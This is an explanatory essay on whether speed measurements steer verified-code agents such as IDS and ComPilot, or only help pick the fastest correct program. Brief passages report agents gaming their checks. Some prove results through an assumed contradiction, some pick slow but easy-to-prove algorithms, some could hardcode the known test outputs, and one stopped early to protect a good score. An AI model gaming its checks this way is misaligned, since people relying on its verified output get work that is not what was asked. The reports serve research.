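# Performance feedback and the search for faster programs among correct ones

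## When two programs are both correct, what is left to choose?

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it write a program, run it, read the result and try again. Programmers use these agents to write new software and to make existing software faster. In both jobs, the agent needs feedback on its attempts. The most common kind is about correctness, or whether the program passed its checks. Some systems also give the agent performance feedback while it is still searching. This feedback consists of measurements of running time, throughput (operations completed per second) or where in the program the time goes.

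A task usually has many correct programs, and these can differ enormously in speed while giving identical answers. One would expect an agent with speed measurements to finish with a faster program than an agent without them. The measurements could lead the agent to try different programs, or they may only help it pick the fastest of the programs it would have tried anyway.

### What a checker covers

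A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. A sorting specification requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in order, but leaves the method open. Bubble sort, which needs on the order of n² steps for n items, therefore satisfies it just as well as merge sort, which needs about n log n. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms that language models must implement and prove correct. Because a correct program may use the wrong algorithm, the benchmark uses a second language model to judge whether each accepted program is the algorithm the task named. Accepted programs often failed this check, in some cases because the model had proved a simpler version, such as Union-Find (a structure that records which items belong to the same group) without the path compression that makes it fast. In Dafny, a language with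 a built-in verifier, 55.8% of the solutions by Google's Gemini-3 Flash passed the verifier, but only 40.3% also passed the judge. Part of that gap comes from cheating, such as assuming a contradiction and deriving everything from it, so the gap overstates how often models substitute an easier algorithm. Still, these substitutions suggest that an agent without speed feedback is likely to favour correct programs that are easy to write and prove, rather than choose among correct programs at random.

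The checker is whatever accepts or rejects candidates, the programs the agent proposes. Checkers differ considerably in how strongly their acceptance indicates that a program is correct.

Tests run the candidate on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers, so they cover only those inputs. Dijkstra (1972) wrote in *The Humble Programmer* that testing is good at showing the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* that an agent that knows the test inputs can write a program that stores their outputs and passes, but returns wrong answers on other inputs.

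Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, use a different check. Before a compiler reorders a loop to make it faster, it runs a legality analysis, which works out which steps depend on the results of others. If each pass of a loop uses a number that the previous pass computed, the passes cannot run at the same time, and the analysis rejects any change that would make them do so. A change that passes the analysis is safe for every input, but only a narrow range of changes can be checked this way. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) describes ComPilot, a system in which a language model proposes sequences of loop transformations from a list of nine (swapping two nested loops, cutting a loop into tiles, running it in parallel and so on) and a compiler checks each sequence. About a third of the proposals were illegal, and nearly another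 third were malformed. The model could not propose a new algorithm, since no sequence of those nine transformations amounts to one. Analyses of this kind also reject any change that the compiler cannot prove safe, even if the change is harmless.

A machine-checked proof covers the widest range of inputs and algorithms. The agent writes the program together with a formal proof that it meets its specification, and a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks every step. An accepted proof covers every input in the stated scope, and the agent can use any algorithm it can write down and prove correct. The proof does not cover everything needed to run the program. Ye and colleagues trust Lean's compiler and runtime, and people who extract Rocq programs into another language to run them must trust the extraction too.

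Rejection is harder to interpret, because a correct program fails the check if its proof is unfinished. As Ye and colleagues note, the agent cannot tell from the failure whether the program is wrong or the proof is incomplete. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), whose IDS system has agents write distributed databases along with their proofs, describes Rocq's checker as free of false positives and false negatives. That is true when the question is whether a given proof establishes a given statement, but not when the question is whether the program is correct. Even when the checker is sound, so that every accepted program is correct, many correct programs are never accepted.

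### A counter, twice

Agarwal and colleagues introduce their subject with about the smallest example possible, a counter. It has a starting state *init*, an operation *inc* that adds one, and an operation *read* that returns the count. The specification consists of two axioms:

- read(init) = 0
- read(inc(s)) = read(s) + 1, for every state s

Neither axiom specifies what a state is. The paper's worked version uses a list whose length is the count, but a plain number also works.

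| | State as a list | State as a number |
|---|---|---|
| init | the empty list | 0 |
| inc(s) | s with one more item in front | s + 1 |
| read(s) | the length of s | s |

Both columns satisfy both axioms. The empty list has length 0, and adding an item to the front of a list increases its length by one. With the number, read just returns the state, so there is even less to prove. Agarwal and colleagues write that "the representation is a free choice" and that the number is more efficient.

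How much more efficient the number version is depends on how often the program reads the counter. To read the list version, the program must count the items, so each read takes time proportional to the length of the list. The number version returns its state immediately. If the program reads the counter after each of a thousand increments, the list version goes through 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 items, while the number version does a thousand immediate reads. With a single read at the end, the list version takes only a thousand extra steps, and with no reads the two versions take almost the same time. The inputs and operations used to measure speed are called the workload, and one program can be called faster than another only for a specified workload.

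A proof that two programs are equal in the ordinary sense cannot show which is faster, because it ignores how they compute. *A cost-aware logical framework* (Niu, Sterling and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem. In the logic of a proof assistant, equal things are interchangeable, so any function must give the same result on both. Insertion sort and merge sort are equal because they return the same output for every input. A function that returned the number of steps a program takes would therefore have to return the same number for both sorts, but they take different numbers of steps. The paper's framework, calf, instead attaches an explicit count of steps to each computation. One can still prove the two sorts equal in a special mode that ignores the counts, but the equation fails outside that mode.

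Proofs about cost are therefore possible, but someone must first define what counts as a step. For sorting, Niu and colleagues count comparisons. That count doesn't give the running time in seconds, which has to be measured by running the program. Ye and colleagues point out that a program with a better proved bound can still run slower, because such bounds leave out constants.

Compilers have long handled correctness and speed separately. According to a comment in the source code of LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, the part that checks whether a loop may process several items at once considers only legality, not profitability. LLVM uses a separate cost estimate to determine whether the change is worth making.

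### Speed as the objective, proof as the constraint

It is possible to do without a written specification altogether if a working program already exists. That program, the reference implementation, then defines correct behaviour, and a faster replacement must agree with it everywhere. Ye and colleagues state the resulting problem in one line. Let f be the reference, f′ the replacement, B the workload, and T(f′, B) the running time of f′ on B. Then:

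**minimise T(f′, B) subject to π : f = f′**

Here π is a proof, which Lean must accept, that the two functions are equal, meaning that f(x) = f′(x) for every input x. The speedup is T(f, B) divided by T(f′, B), so a speedup of 2 means the replacement takes half the time.

The counter fits this form if f(n) stands for "increment n times, then read". Both versions compute f(n) = n, so the constraint holds and only T separates them. However, one version stores a list and the other a number, so their states cannot be equal. When the state is hidden inside a module, Ye and colleagues require only the module's public functions to agree. When callers can access the state, the proof needs a relation that links old states to new ones. For the counter, a list corresponds to a number when its length is that number.

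The proof shows that a program satisfies the constraint, but it has no bearing on speed. The reference program satisfies the constraint too, because f = f is trivially provable, so an agent that learns only whether Lean accepted its proof could return the reference unchanged and have a perfect record. Lean also gives the same "accepted" to a replacement a thousand times faster than the reference and to one that is slower. Only running the programs on B shows which is better. If the agent knows B in advance, it can tune the program to run fast on those particular inputs, but the proof still guarantees the right answer on all others, which tests would not.

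### Stopping, selection and steering

The formula defines the best program without giving any method for finding it. An agent works through candidates one after another, and the rule that generates them is its search policy. Formally, a search policy is a probability distribution over the next candidate, given the task and the history so far:

**P(next candidate | task, history)**

The history contains the earlier candidates, the checker's verdict on each and, where there is performance feedback, a running time. In most agents the distribution is implicit in the language model. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes part of it explicit. Its model reads the record of past experiments, lists several ideas for the next one and assigns a probability to each. A separate program then draws one of the ideas, because the model tends to take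 the first when it draws from its own list.

Performance feedback can act on a search at three points.

Performance feedback can change when the search ends. The search may run until it uses up a fixed budget, or the model may decide when to stop. Merouani and colleagues found that their model often stopped too early, sometimes after a run of failures but also right after a large speedup, apparently to avoid spoiling a good result. Their harness, the software around the agent that runs the checks and benchmarks, can then prompt the model to continue.

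Performance feedback can change which finished candidate somebody keeps, which is called selection. *SpecBench* (2026) compares two agents that both improve a program along a single chain of revisions. One returns the last program in the chain, and the other returns the best-scoring one. Selection can increase the speedup a lot even without a better search policy. ComPilot's typical speedup over the original code was 2.66 for a single run and 3.54 for the best of five. The five runs started from scratch and exchanged no measurements, so the increase comes from making more attempts and picking the best, regardless of what the feedback did inside each run.

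Performance feedback can also steer the search by changing what the agent proposes next. The measurements steer the search if changing only the recorded times, while keeping the task, the earlier candidates and their verdicts the same, would change the probabilities for the next candidate. Strictly speaking, only steering changes the search policy, since stopping later draws more candidates from the same rule and selection acts on candidates that already exist.

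The counter shows how easily the three can be confused. Suppose an agent writes the number version with probability 0.2 on each attempt and the list version otherwise, regardless of earlier attempts. If it stops at the first accepted program, it ends with the fast counter 20% of the time. If it makes ten attempts and keeps the fastest, that rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, without any steering. Now suppose instead that a slow timing for the list version raises the probability of the number version to 0.9 on the next attempt. Two attempts then produce the fast counter 92% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.1). The winning program is the same in every case, so finding out how the agent reached it requires looking at the attempts and how many there were, not just the program's speed.

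A rising progress curve is no better as evidence. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (Yang and Cao, 2026) plots the best score among the first n candidates, R(n) = max(r₁, …, rₙ), which suits its purpose of measuring how soon a search finds something good. But a running maximum can never fall, and an agent that learned nothing from its measurements would also produce a rising curve.

Economists worked on a search problem of this shape long before there were coding agents. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a set of closed boxes, each with an unknown reward, a fee for opening it and a delay. The searcher opens boxes one at a time and in the end takes the single best reward found. The optimal plan assigns each box a "reservation price", which depends only on that box's own fee, delay and odds. The searcher always opens the box with the highest price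 next, and stops once the best reward so far exceeds the price of every box still closed. (Weitzman calls the first half of this the "selection rule". It concerns what to try next, so it is not selection in the sense above.)

In one of Weitzman's examples, a company can develop technology alpha, which saves 100 or 55 with equal odds, or omega, which saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The company should try omega first, although its expected value is much lower. If omega yields 240, the company stops, and if it yields nothing, the company turns to alpha. The result determines whether the search continues and what the company keeps, but it never changes the order of the remaining options, because Weitzman assumes that the rewards are independent and trying one option therefore reveals nothing about the others. The search makes optimal use of its measurements without using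 them to steer. If the options are identical, their order doesn't matter and the company only has to decide when to stop, which is roughly the position of an agent that samples repeatedly from one unchanged prompt.

Steering can help only where one result carries information about the next, a case Weitzman explicitly excluded. Programs seem to fit this case. If reads on the list counter are slow, any other design that has to walk a list may be slow too. Whether a given agent uses that information is an empirical question.

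The literature uses these words in different ways. *AIDE* (2025), which describes a tree-search agent for code, uses "search policy" only for the rule that picks which earlier program to improve, while a separate "coding operator" writes the new version. *AIRA_2* (2026) divides research agents in the same way. Under the definition above, both parts belong to the policy because both affect what comes next. A harness that always builds on the fastest program so far is therefore steering, even if the language model never receives any timings.

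In looser usage, feedback guides the search whenever a system takes in timings and produces a faster program, even if it uses the timings only to decide when to stop or which program to select. Agarwal and colleagues write that performance feedback "steers the agent toward the fastest among multiple verifying candidates". Taken literally, this describes selection, because the candidates have already passed verification. But their system also passes benchmark results to the component that plans new designs, and if those plans change in response, the feedback also steers the search.

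## What happens when a verified-code agent stops receiving speed measurements?

An agent that must supply a proof but never learns how fast its programs run has a reason to choose the programs that are easiest to prove. Those programs may also be slow, depending on the task. Agarwal and colleagues ran IDS, their system for writing distributed databases with proofs, with and without speed measurements, which tests fairly directly what the measurements add.

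### What agents write when only the proof counts

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes Dafny programs along with the annotations that Dafny's verifier needs. The agent gets up to 20 attempts at each task. After a failed attempt it receives the verifier's error messages, sometimes with an example of what went wrong, but never a running time. It was tested on 250 programming competition problems, each with a formal specification, and produced verified programs for 75 of the 100 easy problems, 52 of the 100 medium ones and 14 of the 50 hard ones.

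Competition problems come with time and memory limits, so Breen and colleagues compiled the verified easy and medium programs to Python and ran them on the original tests. Of the 75 easy programs, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. Of the 52 medium programs, only 6 passed, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. In total, 89 of the 127 verified programs would have scored nothing in a competition, although none failed because of a wrong answer.

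The paper gives two reasons for the slowness. First, the specifications require the right answer but generally don't limit the number of steps, so the agent can write a slow program that is easier to verify. Second, Dafny's sets and maps, once compiled to Python, can run more slowly than Python's own, and a compatibility layer that the researchers added only partly fixed this. The totals don't separate the two causes, so some of the 89 programs may be slow even though the agent chose a good algorithm.

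The effect of proof difficulty is easier to see when one can read the programs. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 Lean repositories in two versions. In one, the agent had to prove properties of a reference implementation it could not change. In the other, the agent also wrote the implementation and could pick whatever was easiest to prove.

One repository solves the assignment problem, which asks how to match workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference implementation uses the Hungarian algorithm, a fast method with a lot of internal bookkeeping (409 lines of Lean). Every agent that had to work with this reference proved 12 of the 19 specifications but not the other seven, which include the claim that the result is optimal. To prove that claim, an agent must show how the bookkeeping relates to the best assignment at every step. When the agents could write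 their own program, three of the four model configurations replaced the Hungarian algorithm with a program that lists every possible assignment and keeps one with the lowest total cost. They proved all 19 specifications. Optimality is simple to prove for this program because it does almost literally what the specification describes. But the number of possible assignments grows from about 3.6 million for ten workers to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty, and the *Vero* paper calls the program unusable in production.

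The researchers found five replacements of this kind and concluded that the agents had given up efficiency to make the programs easier to prove. That fits the three assignment programs well, but not the other two, where the agent replaced a hand-written merge sort with the one in Lean's standard library, which is a good algorithm and comes with proofs about it. Across all five cases, the agents proved 250 specifications with their own programs and 201 with the references. The scores for each repository show that 28 of the 49 extra specifications came from one of the merge-sort cases and 21 from the assignment problem.

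Agents also tend to keep the code they write first. In *Vero*, the typical amount of implementation code in every configuration reached its final level in the first half of the 90-minute run, and the agents then worked on proofs. One agent tried to prove that its helper function gave the same results as the reference's, and returned to this lemma in 16 scratch files. It could have made the lemma trivial by redefining its function to match the reference.

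A system can require efficient code without measuring its speed. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean system in which one agent writes the implementation and a judge, also a language model, tests it. The judge rejects code that passes its tests but "misses the required complexity", meaning that the number of steps grows too fast with input size. This rule should catch the program that lists every assignment.

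One of the system's tasks was to find the largest number of pairs that can be formed between two groups when only certain pairs are allowed. The specification requires only the number, so a program that tries every set of pairs would satisfy it. MAESTRO implemented a much faster method, Kuhn's algorithm, and proved it correct in an hour. It is unclear whether the judge influenced this choice, since the model might have used Kuhn's algorithm anyway.

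Two programs can meet the same complexity requirement and still differ several-fold in running time, and the requirement gives the judge no basis for choosing between them. MAESTRO also sends code back for repair when a checked counterexample shows that it is wrong, but a slow program that is correct never produces a counterexample.

### How IDS searches for a program and its proof

IDS abandons a design when the proof gets stuck or the program is slow. The databases it writes are key-value stores, which have two basic operations. *Put* saves a value under a key, and *get* reads it back. A distributed store keeps copies of the data (replicas) on several machines. Updates reach the replicas at different times and sometimes out of order, so a client might save a value, read from another replica and get an older value back. A consistency specification defines which of these anomalies the store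 must prevent.

Agarwal and colleagues used seven specifications. They wrote six of them with an expert. The seventh comes from Chapar, an earlier verified store whose proof took experts 9 to 12 months.

| Specification | What the store guarantees |
|---|---|
| Read-your-writes | A client's reads reflect its own latest write |
| Monotonic reads | A client never reads older data than it has already seen |
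| Monotonic writes | Every replica applies a client's writes in order |
| Read-your-writes and monotonic writes | Both of these guarantees together |
| Causal consistency | A replica answers a read only if it has everything the value depends on |
| Labelled causal consistency | The same, but only for topics the client subscribes to |
| Chapar causal consistency | Chapar's own version of causal consistency |

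Each specification is a simple store that records enough history to define the guarantee. An implementation is correct if clients can observe only behavior that the specification's store could also produce. The agent proves this by showing that every step of the implementation corresponds to a step of the specification.

*Deductive synthesis agents* write the code and proof. They are ordinary coding agents (mostly OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4) under strict instructions. They work in small steps and can leave gaps in a proof, which Rocq accepts if the agent marks them. Rocq checks the file after each step, which takes about four seconds on the Chapar task.

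The paper illustrates this process with a small function that should return true only if every number in a list is below some limit. The agent first writes code that skips any number above the limit. The code compiles, but the proof fails because the function returns true for a list containing only 5 when the limit is 3. The failed proof leads the agent, without any test or timing, to make the function return false when it finds such a number, and the proof then succeeds.

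A second kind of agent, the *inductive synthesis agent*, helps when the first kind is stuck. A coordinator checks for progress at regular intervals. After ten checks without progress, the inductive agent suggests helper lemmas for the current design. After twenty, it acts as a *reloader*. It reads the log of every design so far and why each one failed, then writes a plan for a new design, which a new synthesis agent starts working on.

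This is how IDS got through the Chapar task. The hardest lemma in the proof shows that when a replica delivers an update, it has already seen everything the update depends on. IDS's first design kept each replica's state as one large object, as the specification does, and the agent got stuck because it had to reason about all messages and all replicas together. The reloader switched to a separate entry for each key, recording who wrote the value, when, and what it depended on, which split the lemma into smaller ones that the agent could prove. According to Agarwal and colleagues, "The representation was chosen by what split the proof, not by performance".

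Two further experiments support the idea that the choice of data structure made the difference. In the first, IDS ran without its reloader and failed every run on the three causal specifications, while the full system had succeeded in 8 of 9. In the second, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, received IDS's finished implementations and had to write only the proofs. Its successes rose from 0 to 2 out of 3 runs on monotonic reads, and from 1 to 3 on the combined specification. A good data structure isn't always enough, though, because Claude Code still failed on all three causal specifications.

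The full system produced a verified store in 20 of 21 runs, covering all seven specifications, at an average of 6.9 hours and $106 each. Codex and Claude Code, working alone with the same instructions and budget, each succeeded on two specifications.

### Where speed enters the loop

IDS measures speed before the proof is finished. Once the code is complete, Rocq can translate it into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, even if parts of the proof are missing. The coordinator then runs the benchmark while the agent continues with the proof. Finding out early that a design is too slow saves a lot of work, because the seven stores have between 76 and 126 lines of code each, while their proofs run from 546 to 3,798 lines.

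The appendix describes the timing slightly differently. There, the benchmark runs when an agent reaches a "verifier-clean state" with a new design. The two descriptions are consistent if a file with marked gaps counts as clean.

The benchmark writes its results to a file in the agent's workspace. The coordinator also compares the throughput with a target based on the published reference implementation for that specification. If the design misses the target, the coordinator flags it, and the reloader replaces it at the next opportunity. When the time limit is reached, the coordinator returns the fastest verified store found.

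So a slow result can steer IDS toward a different design. How much detail the reloader gets is less clear. According to the main text, the measurements go to the inductive synthesis agent. However, the reloader's published instructions never mention speed. They tell it to read the design log, a status file and its own earlier plans, and to find a new approach that avoids all recorded failures. The reloader may therefore see a slow design as just another failure to avoid, without figures showing how slow it was or why.

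A design that falls below the speed target triggers a restart, but the paper describes nothing that forces a new design once the target is met. The agent can still read the results file and try something faster, and the coordinator can still pick the fastest store at the end.

### How fast the verified stores are

For the final measurements, Agarwal and colleagues ran the stores on five cloud machines. Four workers each performed 1,000 random operations on 50 keys. The researchers varied the share of puts, took the median of three runs and cut off any run after 180 seconds. They compared the results with expert-written implementations of the same specifications.

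Most of the expert implementations store a replica's contents as a mathematical function from keys to values. Each put wraps the old function in a new one, which returns the new value for the key being written and calls the old function for any other key. This is convenient in a proof, but every put adds a layer, and a get may have to pass through many of them. On monotonic reads, with 20% puts, each earlier put added about 0.21 microseconds to a get. The list version of the counter has the same problem.

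IDS's stores keep one entry per key (or per key and client) in a list or balanced tree, so their size depends on the number of keys and clients, not the number of puts.

| Specification | Structure IDS chose | Throughput against the expert implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Read-your-writes | List | Within 21%, in either direction |
| Monotonic reads | List | Up to 1.4 times |
| Monotonic writes | List | 152,000 operations per second; the expert version timed out |
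| Read-your-writes and monotonic writes | List | 139,000 operations per second; the expert version timed out |
| Causal consistency | Balanced tree | Up to 1.4 times |
| Labelled causal consistency | Balanced tree | No expert version exists |
| Chapar causal consistency | One entry per key | Up to 3 times Chapar's vector-clock version |

The paper says that IDS matches or beats every expert implementation. This slightly overstates the result for read-your-writes, where the expert version is faster when 60 to 70% of operations are puts. A put in IDS's store rebuilds the list, while one in the expert version just adds a layer. IDS's store is faster when most operations are gets.

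The advantage on monotonic reads also depends on the workload. When half the operations are puts, IDS's store is 1.2 times as fast as the expert version after 1,000 operations per worker and 1.4 times as fast after 20,000, because the expert version keeps adding layers. The layers only partly explain why the expert version timed out on two specifications. The protocols for those specifications also check the stored data before every put and don't retry a put that arrives out of order.

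The largest gain, on Chapar, seems to have a different cause. According to the paper's appendix, all the gains come from data structures that stop growing, but its breakdown for Chapar's vector-clock version attributes almost the whole gap to message size, because that version sends about five more bytes with each put. The researchers estimated the effect of each extra byte by comparing the same two programs whose difference they wanted to explain, so a close fit is only weak evidence for this explanation.

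These comparisons are also weak evidence about commercial databases, because the expert versions are research implementations written to accompany formal specifications. Those specifications leave out features such as fault recovery and adding machines while the store is running.

### The same system without speed measurements

In one ablation, Agarwal and colleagues removed the performance feedback and left the rest of IDS in place. Without it, the agent "commits to the first implementation and proof that passes the type-checker". Across the six specifications that have an expert version, the full system's stores were on average 1.42 times as fast as the reduced system's.

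The paper describes one case in detail, monotonic writes, where the first design that IDS verified stored its data in a balanced tree. Without performance feedback, IDS returns that version. When it had feedback, the agent timed the tree against a simple list, found the list faster and switched. Both versions are verified, so the choice did not affect correctness. The paper concludes that "Performance feedback changes the search policy, not the correctness criterion".

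It may seem odd for a list to beat a balanced tree, since trees exist to make searching faster. The researchers timed both structures on monotonic reads, along with the expert version:

| Monotonic reads, half the operations puts | Time per get (microseconds) | Time per put (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert version (layered functions) | 24.83 | 15.40 |
| Balanced tree | 11.40 | 21.12 |
| List | 10.81 | 16.81 |

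The tree has to rebalance itself after puts, which takes time, and with only 50 keys it doesn't save any time on gets. With many thousands of keys the result would probably reverse, because the time to search a list grows in proportion to the number of keys, while the time to search a tree grows only with the logarithm. The specification doesn't include the number of keys, so the benchmark's choice of 50 determined which of the two verified programs counted as better.

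The same harness provided the feedback during the search and measured the final throughput. The full system, unlike the reduced one, could therefore adapt its stores to the workload used for scoring. This is fair if the benchmark resembles the intended use, but the 1.42 figure may not hold for other workloads.

### Did the proof or the measurements make the stores fast?

According to Agarwal and colleagues, the difficulty of the proof pushed the agent towards data structures that stay small, and the speed measurements then favoured the fastest of the designs that could be verified.

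The timings for monotonic reads give a rough idea of the size of each speedup. If gets and puts are equally common, an average operation takes 20.1 microseconds in the expert version, 16.3 with the tree and 13.8 with the list. Moving from layered functions to a tree, the kind of change that the paper credits to the proof, makes the store about 1.24 times as fast. Moving from the tree to the list adds another factor of 1.18, and the paper credits that kind of change to measurement. This is only an illustration, since the researchers included the tree here as a comparison and don't present it as the design that IDS would have returned without feedback.

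Good evidence supports the first half of this account. On monotonic reads, IDS also began with the layered functions, got stuck on the proof and then moved to a list. Codex and Claude Code received the same instructions but kept the specification's default layout and failed.

However, those instructions include a good deal of advice about speed. The agent is told to avoid function types that build up layers under repeated updates, and to keep the state from growing without limit as operations accumulate. The expert versions have this same weakness. The advice wasn't sufficient, since IDS ignored it in its first attempt at monotonic reads, but it may have been necessary. When a proof got stuck, the agent had to find another design, and the instructions ruled out many of the slow ones. No ablation removed this advice. The closest one removed proof-writing tips but kept the design rules.

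In the assignment problem in *Vero*, which had no such rules, three agents wanted an easier proof and wrote a hopelessly slow program. In IDS, the same wish led to faster programs. The difference may lie in the specifications. Listing every assignment is slow, but it follows the specification so closely that the proof is short. For the key-value stores in IDS, following the specification closely meant keeping one large state that the agent couldn't reason about in parts, so it had to use smaller pieces, which happened to be fast as well. If that is right, seeking easier proofs doesn't consistently make programs faster or slower, and IDS's good results may not carry over to problems where the slow solution is the easy one to prove.

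The second half of the account, that measurement picked the fastest of the verified designs, is plausible too, but the ablation can't show how it did so. Removing the performance feedback changed three things together:

- The reduced system stopped at its first verified store, while the full system could continue.
- The full system could compare several verified stores and return the fastest, which the reduced system had no means of doing.
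- The full system restarted designs that fell below the throughput target, and the agent could use the timings when it decided what to write next.

Only the last of these is steering. The monotonic-writes case is consistent with all three. Seeing that the tree was slow may have prompted the agent to think of a list. But the agent might equally have written a list on its second attempt without that information, needing only permission to continue and a speed measurement at the end.

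Extra attempts and selection could explain a gain of a factor of 1.42 without any steering. In the ComPilot experiments by Merouani and colleagues, keeping the best of five independent runs raised the typical speedup by a factor of 1.33, although the comparison is loose because the task and the kind of checker were different. Separating the effects of steering and selection would require a version of IDS that searches for just as long without seeing any timings and returns its fastest store at the end. The IDS paper doesn't include such a version or report how many verified stores each system produced.

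The main evaluation also used only three runs per specification, and the paper gives no margin of error for the 1.42. It reports how often IDS succeeded in each of six other ablations but not in this one, so it's unclear whether pursuing speed ever prevents the agent from finishing a proof. It could, because a restart discards a design whose proof may have been nearly complete.

The paper also tested giving the agent less information about correctness, by replacing Rocq's detailed error messages with a plain "accept" or "reject". The agent then failed on six of the seven specifications in every run, and succeeded on read-your-writes in only one run of three. IDS needs detailed correctness feedback to produce a store reliably, whereas without speed measurements it still produces a store, but a slower one.

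All of this evidence comes from one kind of program. The seven specifications share the same interface and similar proofs, and the researchers found that notes from one specification cut the time for a related one from five hours to three. Each store has only about a hundred lines of code, with a few well-known data structures to choose from. A model may not need timings to come up with options as common as lists and trees. In a less familiar domain, the measurements could matter more or less than they did here.

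## Does feedback redirect the search, or only help pick the winner?

An invented example shows how selection alone could produce a gain as large as the factor of 1.42 in the IDS ablation. Suppose an agent produces one correct program after another and never sees a running time. Each program has a 70% chance of a speedup of 1 (no faster than the baseline), a 25% chance of 1.5 and a 5% chance of 3. A single program then has an average speedup of

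0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.225

Suppose the harness now collects five programs, times them and keeps the fastest. At least one of the five has a speedup of 3 with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. All five have a speedup of 1 with probability 0.70⁵, or 16.8%. In the remaining 60.6% of cases the best speedup is 1.5. The average speedup of the program kept is therefore 1.755, which is 1.43 times the average for a single program, although the agent's proposals haven't changed.

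| Programs written | Chance that at least one has a speedup of 3 | Average speedup of the fastest | Gain over a single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.225 | 1 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 1.755 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 2.09 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 78.5% | 2.68 | 2.19 |

Steering would change the odds of writing each kind of program. Suppose the timing of the first program leads the agent to write the fastest kind 20% of the time from then on, and the slowest kind only 55% of the time. The best of five then averages 2.38, which is 1.95 times the figure for a single program. Selection accounts for a factor of 1.43 and steering for another 1.36, but someone who compared only the first program with the final winner would see the combined 1.95 and couldn't tell how much came from each.

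Selection can matter a great deal even with only two programs to choose from. Merouani and colleagues compared ComPilot with Pluto, an established optimiser that rearranges loops using a mathematical model of what should be fast, without running the result. The best of five ComPilot runs produced programs that were on average 2.94 times as fast as Pluto's. When the researchers instead used the original program wherever Pluto had made it slower, ComPilot's advantage fell to 1.78 times. Timing each Pluto program once, only to decide whether to keep it, therefore made Pluto's results 1.65 times as fast on average.

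### Five versions of the same agent

To test whether feedback steers the search or only helps select the winner, one could run the same agent on the same tasks in five versions. All but the first would produce the same number of candidates.

| Version | What the agent sees before each attempt | What the harness returns |
|---|---|---|
| First accepted | Only the task | The first accepted candidate |
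| Independent attempts | Only the task | The fastest accepted candidate |
| Verdicts | Its earlier candidates, and whether the checker accepted each | The fastest accepted candidate |
| True timings | The same, plus the running time of each accepted candidate | The fastest accepted candidate |
| Shuffled timings | The same, but with the running times swapped at random between candidates | The fastest accepted candidate |

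The harness always uses the true running times to pick the winner, even when the agent sees false ones or none.

The difference between "first accepted" and "independent attempts" measures the effect of selection. Going from "independent attempts" to "verdicts" adds memory and feedback about correctness. This could produce faster programs even though the agent learns nothing about speed, because an agent that stops repeating its mistakes gives the harness more accepted candidates to choose from.

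Comparing an agent given true timings with one given verdicts shows whether performance feedback helps, but doesn't fully show why. Seeing timings might simply remind the agent that speed matters, or encourage it to try bolder changes. An agent given shuffled timings gets the same reminder but can't use them to identify which candidates were fast. If true timings lead to faster programs than shuffled ones, the agent must be using the information in them.

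The benefit of the feedback can only be measured by comparing true timings with verdicts alone. The gap between true and shuffled timings can overstate it, because false timings can mislead the agent and leave it worse off than with no timings. True timings could also steer the search but make the results worse, if the agent responds to them by giving up too early on designs that needed more work.

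Shuffling also works poorly when few candidates have been accepted. With one, there is nothing to shuffle, and with two, a random shuffle has a 50% chance of changing nothing. Using running times from a different run would avoid this. Some harnesses also use the times to choose which program the agent edits next, so the experimenter has to decide whether to shuffle the times used for that choice too. Shuffling only the times in the prompt tests whether the language model uses them, while shuffling both tests the whole system.

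### ComPilot without feedback

ComPilot suits this question because its compiler accepts only correct candidates, so accepted candidates differ only in speed. Merouani and colleagues used 30 numerical programs, each at five input sizes, and let the model propose 30 sequences of transformations for each. The model normally received a report on every proposal, but in the ablation it received none.

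The typical speedup was 2.66 with feedback and 2.01 without, a ratio of 1.32. The paper's text gives the difference as about 23%, close to the 24% drop in speedup when feedback is removed. The gap widened as the number of proposals grew, as one would expect if the model was learning from the reports.

The same paper gives the typical speedup after a single proposal as 1.41. At that point the model hasn't received any reports, so this figure should apply to both versions. The rise from 1.41 to 2.66 then divides into two parts. Making thirty proposals and keeping the fastest contributes a factor of 1.43 without any feedback, and feedback contributes a further 1.32. (The resemblance to the invented example is a coincidence.)

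The 1.32 cannot be credited to timings alone, because the ablation also removed reports of whether a proposal was malformed and whether the compiler had found it illegal. Even with feedback, only 36.1% of the proposals ran. Nearly 60% of first proposals were illegal, and that share fell as the conversation went on. Without reports of illegal proposals, the model would probably make more of them, leaving fewer programs to choose from and a slower winner, even if timings had no effect.

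Results from other models suggest that this matters. GPT-4o, with 38% of its proposals runnable, reached a typical speedup of 2.63, while Codestral, with 15% runnable, reached 1.75. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't settle the question. Testing a version of ComPilot that reported legality but not speed would settle it.

Another ablation bears only indirectly on timings. It removed the prompt's description of the processor, including its number of cores and cache sizes, and made no significant difference. Merouani and colleagues suggest that the model may be unable to use these details, or that the measured speedups already provide the information it needs. They didn't test either explanation.

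The main results come from Gemini 2.0 Flash. With GPT-4o, the advantage from feedback was larger, at about 40%. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and it's hard to guess how the result would change with current ones. A stronger model should propose fewer illegal transformations, which would make legality reports less useful. It may also choose good transformations from the start, or it may make better use of timings.

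With 25 proposals, one long conversation reached a typical speedup of 2.58, while the best of five separate conversations with five proposals each reached 2.39. With 75 proposals, one conversation reached 3.06 and the best of five with 15 proposals each reached 3.13. The separate conversations share no feedback with one another, so having all the earlier results in one conversation helped at 25 proposals but had no advantage over five fresh starts at 75.

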